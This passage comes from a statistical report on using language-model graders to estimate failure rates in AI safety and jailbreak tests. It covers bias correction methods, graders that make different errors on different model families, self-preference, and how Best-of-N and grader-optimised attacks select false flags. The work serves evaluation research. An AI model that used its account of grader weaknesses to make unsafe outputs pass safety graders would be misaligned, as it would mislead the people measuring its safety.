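The equivalent sample size n₀ adds a fixed number of human trials, while correcting the grader with same-model labels effectively multiplies the number of labels people have already provided. In the earlier example, the grader was worth 53 human trials after bias correction. A multiplier of 1.5 adds the equivalent of 25 labels if people have labelled 50 transcripts and about 200 if they have labelled 400. It matches the 53-trial gain at roughly 105 labels.

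The multiplier provides no benefit without labels, since 1.5 times zero is zero, whereas n₀ is still 53. But n₀ holds only if the new model resembles the audited ones, which the multiplier doesn't require. Labelling an existing transcript is also usually cheaper than running a human trial, because nobody has to devise the attack.

A result from Shen and colleagues shows that the difference comes from having to estimate the grader's error rates. If the evaluator knew the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly, each graded transcript would be worth ρ² of a human label, and the gain would again be a sum. In the example, the 9,600 unlabelled transcripts would be worth about 3,200 labels. When the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from the 400 labels, the same transcripts are worth about 190, so the evaluator loses nearly all the information in the grader's scores.

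Error rates taken from another source, such as a developer's documentation or audits of other models, bias the estimate if they are wrong. In the example, assuming a false-positive rate of 4% when the true rate is 5% raises the estimate by about 1.1 percentage points. A ten-point mistake in the sensitivity changes it by only about 0.6 points, because few transcripts are failures. Taking the rates from other models, known as shared calibration, is valid only if the grader has the same error rates on all the models.

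### When a grader cannot double the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

This result assumes that labels and grader verdicts are both yes or no, people label a random sample, and the estimator is unbiased. It also assumes that the grader's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% and no higher than the tested model's score. On a quiz, that score is the tested model's accuracy. In a safety test, it is the share of the model's replies that are safe, so a grader is within the upper limit if it makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures. The example grader does, because it agrees with people on 94.25% of transcripts, while 95% of the replies are safe.

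For safety testing, the condition simplifies to at least half of the flags being false, because the grader's mistakes are its false flags plus its misses, the model's failures are the correct flags plus the same misses, and the misses cancel. This is enough to prove the limit for any grader with J above zero. The formulas above imply that ρ² = J × λ, where λ is the share of flagged transcripts that are failures minus the share of unflagged transcripts that are failures. J cannot exceed 1, and λ cannot exceed one half if at least half of the flags are false, so ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most 2.

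The evaluator can therefore check the condition by labelling a few dozen flags. At a failure rate of 5%, a grader with specificity 0.999 escapes the limit, since 98% of its flags are correct, and its multiplier is 4.4. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general version of the limit for PPI, in which a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model can at most quadruple the effective number of labels. The limit is harder to escape when failures are rarer. If a model fails 0.5% of the time, the grader has to agree with people on more than 99.5% of transcripts.

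The experiments measured the best possible multiplier on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one model's answers served as the answer key for grading another. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 replaced experts in judging which of two replies was better. The multiplier stayed below 2 except when the strongest models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below 2. Using the grader's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier somewhat, and took it slightly above 2 for one more model. All these models are from 2023 and 2024, and neither benchmark concerns safety, so the theorem is better evidence here than the experiments.

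The limit applies to random labelling, and an evaluator who chooses which transcripts to label can exceed it. With 200 labels on flagged transcripts and 200 on unflagged ones, as in the earlier audit, the example grader gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. Matching that with a random sample and no grader would take about 870 labels, so the multiplier is about 2.2, even though more than half of the flags are false. Dorner and colleagues mention that choosing what to label can avoid their limit, and note that evaluators can also gain more on tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

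### Gains in practice

The evalstats software package, which accompanies *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, includes simulations of how much a grader helps when comparing two systems. At a ρ² of 0.4, the corrected scores were as precise as 1.57 times as many human labels on average, and 1.36 times as many in the worst case. At a ρ² of 0.2, the worst case was 1.06 times as many. The paper recommends using a grader only if ρ² is at least about 0.4, and dropping it if ρ² is below 0.2. These thresholds are a judgment about whether the gain justifies the trouble, since PPI++ does little harm at any ρ². The example grader, with a ρ² of 0.335, is between them. To reach 0.4, it would need a specificity of about 0.965 at a failure rate of 5%, or about 0.996 at a failure rate of 0.5%.

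For runs that are not very large, the paper gives a formula for the effective number of labels:

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

where N is the total number of graded transcripts. The 400 labels in the example are worth 589 in a run of 10,000 and 501 in a run of 1,000.

The paper advises at least 15 human labels for each system tested, and preferably 30. Even 30 is far too few when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 5%, 30 labels have about a one in five chance of containing no failures. Rogan-Gladen then cannot estimate the grader's sensitivity, PPI++ returns zero, and plain PPI can return a negative rate. The paper's advice on tuning the grader is sounder for safety tests. An evaluator who rewrites the grader's prompt after seeing its mistakes on the labelled transcripts should not use those labels for the correction, because the grader will probably make more mistakes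 on the rest of the run than on those transcripts.

ρ² depends on how common failures are, as agreement scores do, so the evaluator has to measure it at the failure rate of the transcripts being evaluated. Li and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.71 for their graders on reasoning traces and 0.74 on final replies, but on a sample balanced across types of failure. If half the transcripts were failures, the example grader would have a kappa of 0.75 and a ρ² of 0.58, enough to more than double the effective number of labels. At a failure rate of 0.5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be 0.13 and it would increase the effective number of labels by 6%.

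von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, report what a weak grader adds in a real test. They studied systems that retrieve documents before answering a question, and wanted to know how often each system behaved properly, either by answering correctly from the right documents or by declining to answer when it hadn't found them. Starting from 200 human-labelled examples, they added 5,000 graded by GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for proper behaviour narrowed only from 0.094 to 0.080. For the share of correct answers it narrowed from 0.125 to 0.115. The average error of the estimates hardly changed in either case.

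Von Däniken and colleagues blame the small gain on the grader's high false-positive rate, and the multiplier supports that explanation. When judging whether answers were correct, GPT-4o-mini accepted 88% of the right ones and 43% of the wrong ones. If about 30% of answers were right, ρ² is about 0.17, and the 200 labels combined with the grader's scores should give about as much precision as 240 labels alone. That would narrow the interval from a width of 0.125 to 0.114, almost exactly what they found. They could have predicted the small gain from the 200 labelled examples before grading the other 5,000.

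Even with a good multiplier, the evaluator still needs people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also studies how many human labels an evaluation needs once it has a grader. It accepts that a grader may replace people when the stakes are low and what is being measured is well defined, but treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment.

### Whether a panel of graders helps

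The correction is the same when an evaluator has several graders vote to try to cancel out their mistakes, because the vote is itself a grader whose errors people can measure on the labelled transcripts. Three copies of the example grader with independent errors would have a combined sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.993, and the multiplier would rise from 1.5 to 4.3. If all three always made the same mistakes, it would stay at 1.5. If they acted as a single grader on half of the transcripts and independently on the other half, it would be about 2.0.

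Real graders share many of their mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label 1,000 items in each of three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item already had labels from 100 people, who often disagreed. The panel's split of votes matched the people's about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would on the three tasks. A similar panel judging whether online comments were toxic did about as well as 1.5 people. Li, Yu and Li extrapolate that the 32 models had already reached 94% to 96% of what an unlimited panel could achieve on the language tasks, so adding more models of the same kind would barely help.

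Changing a panel's members worked better than adding more. In panels of five or seven, the authors replaced one or two of the most accurate models with models that ranked 15th or lower individually but made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its measured diversity by 25% to 56%. The authors chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

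The study's figure of "2.3 people" describes how well a panel reproduces human disagreement. It doesn't determine the panel's label multiplier, which depends on its ρ² with the final human label. But the finding about shared mistakes still applies, and it suggests that three dissimilar graders are better value than thirty similar ones. It may also help to keep the number of votes instead of reducing it to a majority verdict. Chen and colleagues show how to correct a grader with several score levels by estimating the human result separately at each level. Three graders give four possible vote counts, and the evaluator needs enough labelled failures to estimate the failure share for each.

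### Labels from a different set of attacks

All these corrections assume that the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the graded ones, or at least come from the same distribution. Evaluators will often want to use transcripts from a human red-team campaign because they are already labelled, but doing so violates this assumption.

Suppose the model fails on 20% of human attacks and 5% of automated ones. The example grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, and flags 8.75% of the automated transcripts. The evaluator corrects that score with labels from the human campaign. Even with unlimited labels, most of the methods give the wrong answer:

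| Method | Estimate for automated attacks (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 20% |
| PPI | 8.75% |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood | 11.6% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5% |

Plain PPI leaves the grader's estimate unchanged because the failure rate on the human attacks is 20%, this grader's crossover, where its average error is zero. PPI++ does worse because it applies the proportions of failures among flagged and unflagged transcripts in the human attacks (80% and 5%) to the automated run, where the true proportions are 46% and 1%. Only Rogan-Gladen recovers the right rate, because it uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how common failures are. Lee and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations and recommend Rogan-Gladen mainly for this reason.

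That advice makes sense when the labelled set differs from the graded one only in its failure rate. Human and automated attacks usually differ in other ways too, and the grader may make more mistakes on the human ones. If it wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless human transcripts instead of 5%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the automated failure rate would be about 1%. If it flagged 10%, the estimate would be negative. Lee and colleagues note that the grader's errors may depend on features such as length and style, and they discuss an extension that accounts for them, but the evaluator would have to know which features matter.

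PPI++ or unrestricted maximum likelihood is the best default when the labels are a random sample of the graded run. If labels are scarce, limits on the grader's error rates are worth trying. Rogan-Gladen is a fallback for labels from elsewhere, provided that a check on some of the graded transcripts shows similar error rates. If people can label 100 randomly chosen automated transcripts, the PPI++ estimate will have a standard error of about 1.8 points. With labels from the human campaign, PPI++ is off by 6.6 points, and more labels from that campaign would not reduce this error.

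## Evidence that a grader errs differently on different model families

Shared calibration assumes a grader has the same error rates on every model, and using the equivalent sample size n₀ assumes the grader's bias varies no more on new models than on the audited ones. Both can give badly wrong estimates for a new model family if the grader makes different mistakes on it.

### Why one grader makes different mistakes

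Some model families refuse in one sentence, and others refuse and then discuss the topic at length. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes replies that open with a refusal but still advance the harmful goal, and others that sound cooperative but contain nothing usable. Attacks can also make a model produce confused text that looks harmful at a glance.

These habits are enough to change a grader's error rates. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of plain refusals and 30% of refusals that go on to discuss the topic harmlessly. Family A adds such a discussion to 5% of its safe replies, and family B adds one to 40%. The grader's error rate on each type of reply is the same for both families, but it wrongly flags 2.5% of A's safe replies and 12.6% of B's. Even if neither family ever failed, the grader would report a failure rate about five times as high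 for B as for A.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which both graders, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, often marked a safe type of reply distinctive to Claude 2.1 as harmful. The graders rarely made this mistake on other models.

*Style Over Substance* (2026) tests how style affects graders by adding text to replies without changing their content. When a disclaimer was added at the start, a Claude grader changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on ten replies and never changed it the other way. Other graders became more lenient. In the two worst combinations of grader and added text, the verdict flipped on 13 of 28 and 6 of 18 disinformation replies that the grader had originally scored correctly. The same stylistic habit can therefore give a model family worse scores from one grader and better scores from another.

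A language-model grader may also favour text that resembles its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that link this preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Text from the grader's own model family is likely to have lower perplexity for that grader.

### When changing the grader reverses the ranking

In the Claude comparison mentioned earlier, Claude Haiku looked safer by 16 points under the rule-based grader, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked safer by 28 points under the ChatGPT grader.

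The flag-rate equation limits the possible explanations. If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on models A and B, subtracting one flag rate from the other leaves

flag rate of A − flag rate of B = J × (θ of A − θ of B)

As long as J is above zero, the grader puts the two models in the right order. Two such graders applying the same rule must therefore agree on the order, apart from sampling noise. They disagreed here, so unless chance or a difference in the rules caused the reversal, at least one of them made different errors on the two models, though the rates alone don't show which one.

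A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still make different errors on them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and a grader is 80% accurate on each, but it flags 46% of the first model's responses and 60% of the second's. Its sensitivity and specificity must therefore be 0.76 and 0.84 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. Youden's J is 0.60 for both, so it doesn't reveal the difference either. An evaluator needs the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates on each model, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely report a grader's performance separately by model.

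### What "A Coin Flip for Safety" found

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest human-labelled study here of how graders' errors depend on the model and the attack. Its researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used five attacks on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen 3 32B. The attacks were:

- direct prompting, which sends the plain request, with repeated sampling
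- GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request
- GCG-REINFORCE, which also uses a grader's verdicts to guide the optimisation
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request
- Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request, samples many replies and keeps the one that a grader considers most harmful

People scored 6,642 replies from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid outside labellers for the other 4,272. They compared the labels with the verdicts of four published graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

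For the accuracy comparison, the researchers balanced the data so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of failures and non-failures, which left 2,746 replies. Random guessing would be right on half of these, and the graders averaged 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. On a balanced set, accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2, so 57% corresponds to a J of only 0.14.

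Accuracy depended on both the model and the attack. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. These replies were among the hardest of Llama's to grade, but Gemma's were considerably easier, so one correction per attack wouldn't work for both models. On average, replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to grade.

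The 13-point gap is only about two standard errors, because 2,746 replies spread over 20 combinations leaves about 137 in each. The researchers also chose it as an illustration from many possible comparisons, so the broader pattern across models and attacks is better evidence.

Moving the cutoff didn't fix the problem. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, is the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. It is 0.5 for a grader with no information. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the area ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

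### Why those graders are probably better than a coin toss

People labelled only replies that another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had flagged. This saved a lot of labelling, because most attacks fail and most failed attacks end in an obvious refusal. But it also removed nearly all the easy cases, and the remaining replies included the fine-tuned grader's false flags, which other graders may well get wrong too.

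Suppose the example grader, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, is tested this way, and the filter has the same error rates. Suppose also that the two graders share many mistakes, so that the example grader flags 90% of the failures that the filter flags and 80% of the harmless replies that the filter wrongly flags. On a balanced sample of filtered replies, the example grader's accuracy would be (90% + 20%) / 2, or 55%, which is barely above the 50% expected from chance, even though its J on all transcripts is 0.75.

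The near-chance figures therefore describe difficult replies in artificial proportions. They can't be used as the sensitivity and specificity in the flag-rate equation for a whole run. The filter also makes the comparison between models less certain, because StrongREJECT may remove different kinds of replies from different models. The labelling rule counted partial compliance as failure and ignored whether the harmful instructions would work, so some of the measured errors may come from graders applying a different rule.

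The counts in the paper need correcting too. It gives 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. Either the counts or the percentages are the wrong way round. The paper also mentions that the number of replies falls steadily as the score rises from 1 to 5. If so, the two harmless scores must account for at least two-fifths of the replies, which rules out 22%. The likely totals are 5,205 harmless and 1,437 harmful. About four in five of the labelled StrongREJECT flags were then false, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the set as "relatively balanced". (The total also appears once as 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642.)

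### Attacks that select the grader's mistakes

Some attacks generate many replies and keep the one that a grader rates as most harmful. This finds real failures, but it also finds replies that the grader wrongly flags. If a model never fails and the grader wrongly flags a share f of its replies, the chance of at least one false flag among N independent replies is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ:

| False flags per reply | 1 reply | 100 replies | 10,000 replies |
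|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. With 10,000 attempts, even a grader that mislabels only one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful would record a successful attack on most requests to a perfectly safe model.

Selection also magnifies differences between families. Suppose two models from different families never give an unsafe reply, but the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of one model's replies and 1% of the other's. With one reply per request, the reported failure rates differ by less than a percentage point. If only the reply graded most unsafe out of 100 is counted for each request, the rates are about 10% and 63%. An audit of single replies would find a difference that looks too small to matter.

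Optimising an attack against a grader's verdicts can also exploit the grader's weaknesses unintentionally, because a false flag earns the same reward as a real failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear rise in human-rated harmfulness as attacks were optimised, but this result is weaker than it looks because the filter had already removed most refusals, including those from the early stages.

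In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct. Like Gao's correction, this removes false flags but doesn't add back missed failures. The corrected ranking could still be wrong if StrongREJECT misses more failures under some attacks than others.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request rather than stopping at the first. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being correct, ten flagged replies give a 92% chance that the attack worked at least once. But false flags on the same request are often alike, so the true chance may be much lower. Having people read the selected reply is safer.

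### Whether graders favour their own family

A grader that favoured its own model family would presumably flag fewer of that family's replies, so it would catch fewer failures but also make fewer false flags. This is hard to test for, since the grader's own replies might score highly just because they are good.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this by comparing replies that people rated equally. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, their model is

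grader's score = grader's usual level + β × human score + γ + λ

Here β measures how closely the grader follows the human ratings. The self-bias, γ, applies only when the grader wrote the reply, and the family bias, λ, applies only when another model from its family did. In one illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate a reply from the grader and a reply from another model at 0.5 each, the grader scores its own reply 0.65 and the other model's 0.40.

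They had nine models answer 596 prompts, and each model then graded all 5,364 replies on up to six qualities, such as helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained people rated every reply as well. These were the results:

| Family | Bias towards own replies | Bias towards the rest of the family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | Positive |
| Claude | Positive for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Positive |
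| Llama | Negative for Llama 3 8B | None found |
| Mistral | Small overall | None found |

The biases were small, with self-bias around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. But the strongest models scored so close together that a bias of this size could change their order. The main findings held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, removed the weakest models, or replaced the human ratings with scores from graders outside the family.

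This is good evidence that family bias exists in ratings of quality. It is much weaker evidence about safety tests, because the researchers avoided potentially harmful prompts and all nine models are several generations old. A bias of 0.02 in a quality score also doesn't convert to percentage points in a flag rate.

Other studies disagree about how large and how general the effect is. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found some self-preference in all of them but relatively little in GPT-4o. In 9 of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models, the grading model favored the other model's output. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would show this preference about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a family effect.

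*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of graders' apparent preference for their own answers comes from uncertainty. A grader that can't tell which answer is better will sometimes choose its own bad answer, but it might have chosen another model's equally bad answer just as often. The researchers reproduced four influential studies with a comparison group to account for this. Uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the experiments that had reported self-preference no longer showed a statistically significant effect, though some evidence of bias remained.

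The safety studies don't show a strong family effect either. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks to children, compared failure rates under several graders and found no strong tendency for them to favour models from their own family. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro used alone, which was also the least stable grader and agreed least with people.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models acting as mental health counsellors, had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite grade the same replies. They agreed on 60% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5, but only 41% of those from Llama 3.1, which belongs to neither grader's family. When two graders disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, one of them must be wrong, so one grader was wrong on at least 59% of the Llama replies. Part of the difference may come from how often each model failed, which also affects agreement. The results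 still suggest that errors can vary considerably between models even when graders don't favour their own family.

Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, provide some evidence that a grader's errors are similar across model families. They checked a GPT-4o grader against people on 200 disinformation replies, half from GPT models and half from Llama models. Agreement between two people and the grader was very high for attacks about the United States (kappa 0.96) and lower for attacks about India (0.65), mainly because one person was unusually reluctant to label replies as failures. The grader's failure rates were also higher for the GPT models than for the Llama models, the opposite of what we would expect if it simply favoured its own family. But Llama may really have failed less often, and 100 replies per family is too few to rule out a modest difference in error rates.

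### Frontier models and large benchmarks

The MLCommons benchmark that Maple and colleagues describe used one grader to test eight open models from seven developers in 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The grader missed 16.4% of failures and wrongly flagged 37.9% of non-failures, but those figures pool all the models, so they don't show whether its error rates differ between models. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary between systems and attacks. They hope that grading each system relative to a reference system will correct for errors that all systems share, but it can't correct for errors that differ between systems.

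The pooled error rates can't have applied to the benchmark. A flag rate must be between the false-flag rate and the sensitivity, here 37.9% and 83.6%, but the benchmark's flag rate under attack was 18.65%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would therefore give a failure rate of about −42%. The error rates came from 859 labelled replies by 12 models to only 15 requests, while the benchmark used 264 requests. The grader's errors therefore changed between two sets of transcripts in the same project, but we can't tell from these figures whether the models, the requests or the attacks caused the change.

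Three of the eight models had lower flag rates under attack than on plain requests. These models may have recognised the attacks and refused, or failed to understand them. The grader may also have failed to decode some harmful replies. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart, so the models' apparent resistance may partly be grader error.

Measuring a grader's errors separately for each model requires many labels. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports labels for 660 flagged replies, of which 358 were unsafe, a precision of 54%. But the model with the fewest flagged replies in the sample had only 16, so a precision near 54% for that model would have a margin of error of about 24 points.

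Timm and colleagues did publish error rates for individual frontier models. Their grader's miss rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 look almost the same, and they conclude that its errors don't affect comparisons between models. But they chose about half of the replies from these two models because the grader had flagged them, and the flagged share of the sample was larger for Grok. Regrouping their final labels by the grader's verdict gives a different picture:

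| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published miss rate | 24.7% (21 of 85) | 23.0% (37 of 161) |
| Flagged share of the sample | 40% | 55% |
| Failures among unflagged replies | 20% (21 of 104) | 36% (37 of 102) |
| Sensitivity if 20% of all replies were flagged | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The similar published miss rates don't show that the grader's errors are stable across the two models, because its sensitivity also depends on the share of replies it flagged in the full run. If it flagged a fifth of each model's replies, it was clearly less sensitive on Grok. If it flagged 40% of Grok's replies and 20% of Gemini's, its sensitivity on Grok would be 0.64, higher than on Gemini. Even if the published miss rates are compared directly, the true miss rate on Gemini could be anywhere from about 9 points lower than on Grok to about 13 points higher.

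The grader's errors also varied by subject. It missed 33% of the labelled failures in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. These rates are rough because they come from the same partly balanced sample, but they suggest another reason the grader's error rates could differ between model families. A model that fails mostly on biology would look safer than one that fails equally often but mostly on cybersecurity, even if the grader had the same error rates for both models within each subject.

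The false-flag rates for the safest models are easier to interpret, because Timm and colleagues drew those transcripts at random. The grader wrongly flagged none of 100 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and 2 of 100 from GPT-5.5. This difference could easily be chance, but if it were real, it would be twice the failure rate of a model that fails 1% of the time.

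## How the weighting fails when bias differs by family

An evaluator can apply the weighting correctly to a new model from an unfamiliar family and still report a wrong failure rate with a narrow confidence interval.

### A worked failure

Suppose an evaluator has audited the example grader on models from four families, all of which fail about 8% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the grader flags 11% of their transcripts, so the evaluator subtracts an average bias of 3 points. The error that remains varies little between models, with a τ of 1 point. At a failure rate of 8%, the grader is then worth

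n₀ = 0.0736 / 0.0001 = 736 human trials

A developer outside those four families releases a new model, which also fails 8% of the time. Human red-teamers run 150 trials on it, so the grader gets a weight of 736 / 886, or 0.83.

Models in the new family refuse in one plain sentence. The grader never flags these refusals as failures, so its specificity rises to 1, but its sensitivity falls to 0.75. It flags 6% of the transcripts, the evaluator subtracts the usual 3 points for false flags, and the corrected score is 3%. Individual models in the family vary around this with the same τ of 1 point. The corrected score is 5 points too low, mainly because the evaluator subtracted false flags that the grader never made.

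The combined estimate averages

0.83 × 3% + 0.17 × 8% ≈ 3.85%

The formula gives the estimate a standard error of √(0.0736 / 886), or about 0.9 points, so a typical 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 5.6%. If the developer had set a limit of 6%, the whole interval would be below it. An interval calculated this way would contain the true rate in only about one test in 200.

The real typical error is much larger than 0.9 points. The grader's squared error on this family is 5² + 1², or 26 squared points, and the variance of the human rate is 4.9, which gives

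mean squared error = 0.83² × 26 + 0.17² × 4.9 ≈ 18

The combined estimate has a root-mean-square error of about 4.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the human trials alone. The evaluator ran 150 human trials and claimed the precision of 886, but the combined estimate was only about as accurate as one from 41 human trials.

The right n₀ for this family was 0.0736 / 0.0026, or about 28. With that value, the grader's weight would have been 0.16 and the typical error 2.0 points. So even an evaluator who knew the size of the family bias, but not its direction, would have gained very little from the grader.

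### When combining stops helping

Write d for the family bias (the average error left on a family after the evaluator subtracts the overall bias), v for the variance of the human rate and w for the grader's weight. Combining helps only if the mean squared error of the combination is below v:

w²(d² + τ²) + (1 − w)²v < v

Moving the human term to the right and dividing by w² leaves

d² + τ² < v(2 − w) / w

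In the example, the right-hand side is 4.9 × 1.17 / 0.83, or 6.9 squared points. Subtracting τ² leaves 5.9, and taking the square root gives a break-even family bias of about 2.4 points. Oberst and colleagues call this limit the bias threshold and recommend simulating a combination at a range of possible biases before using it.

If the weight comes from the n₀ formula, the condition becomes simpler:

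d² + τ² < v + 2 × (the error variance the evaluator assumed)

This version shows why extra human trials don't make the method safer. They reduce v, so they also reduce the bias that the combination can tolerate. Here is the worked example with different numbers of human trials:

| Human trials | Grader's weight | Break-even family bias (points) | Typical error of combination (points) | Typical error of human trials alone (points) |
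|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.94 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 150 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

With 2,000 human trials, the combined estimate is fairly accurate, but using the human results alone would still more than halve its typical error.

### Comparing two models

Developers often care more about whether a new model is safer than the last one than about either failure rate. The error that family bias adds to such a comparison is

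w(new) × d(new) − w(old) × d(old)

If both models come from the new family and have the same number of human trials, the grader lowers both estimates by about 4.2 points, so the difference between them is right on average. But if the grader underestimates one model's failure rate by 5 points and overestimates the other's by 5 points, two models that both fail 8% of the time would get estimates of about 3.8% and 12.2%.

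The cancellation depends on equal weights as well as equal biases. Suppose both models come from the new family, but one has 150 human trials and the other has 1,000. The grader has a weight of 0.83 for the first model and 0.42 for the second, so it lowers the first estimate by 4.2 points and the second by 2.1. The first model looks about 2 points safer only because it had fewer human trials. An evaluator comparing models should therefore give the grader the same weight for each.

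### Shared calibration makes the error larger

Instead of subtracting an average bias, the evaluator could take the grader's sensitivity and specificity from the four known families and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the new model. This copes better when models fail at different rates, but it does worse in the worked example:

(0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 ≈ 1.3%

The estimate is now 6.7 points too low instead of 5, because the correction divides the error by J.

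Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general formula. Suppose the evaluator measures the grader's error rates on known models and applies them to a new one with failure rate θ. With large samples, the bias is

[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

where each change is the value on the new model minus the value on the known ones, and J comes from the known ones. In the example this is (0.08 × −0.05 − 0.92 × 0.05) / 0.75, or −6.7 points. Nearly all of it comes from the specificity.

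Fiedler also shows that switching methods doesn't avoid the division by J. If a grader has the same error rates on two models, the measured difference between their failure rates is J times the true difference, so any method that relies on shared error rates has to divide by J. PPI++, normally the more stable correction, becomes Rogan-Gladen when the labels come from a different model. At a J of 0.25, the division quadruples the error that any mismatch in error rates adds to the estimate.

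Lee and colleagues are right that Rogan-Gladen tolerates a change in the failure rate. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested it on human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. They changed the balance of outcomes in the labelled set and found that the average bias stayed below 0.7 points. Their own method learns how the grader's numerical scores relate to the labels. When the balance matched, its typical error was 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 for Rogan-Gladen, but its bias grew in proportion to any mismatch. Neither method is reliable if the grader behaves differently on the new model.

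### What Fiedler found

Fiedler first simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. In one set, J differed by only 0.05. The 95% intervals from shared calibration still contained the true difference too rarely, even when J was moderate, and their coverage worsened as J fell. In another set, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. At the largest gap, shared calibration had more bias and worse intervals than the raw scores. With labels from each model, PPI++ intervals had close to 95% coverage throughout the first set, and their coverage remained fairly stable in the second.

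The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A grader read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. The answer key supplied the true labels. For shared calibration, Fiedler measured the grader's error rates on Qwen alone and applied them to both models, as a developer might when a new model arrives and they can't afford more labels.

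The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The last two columns use the same total number of labels, which PPI++ splits between the models.

| Subject | Grader | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared calibration | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
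| | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
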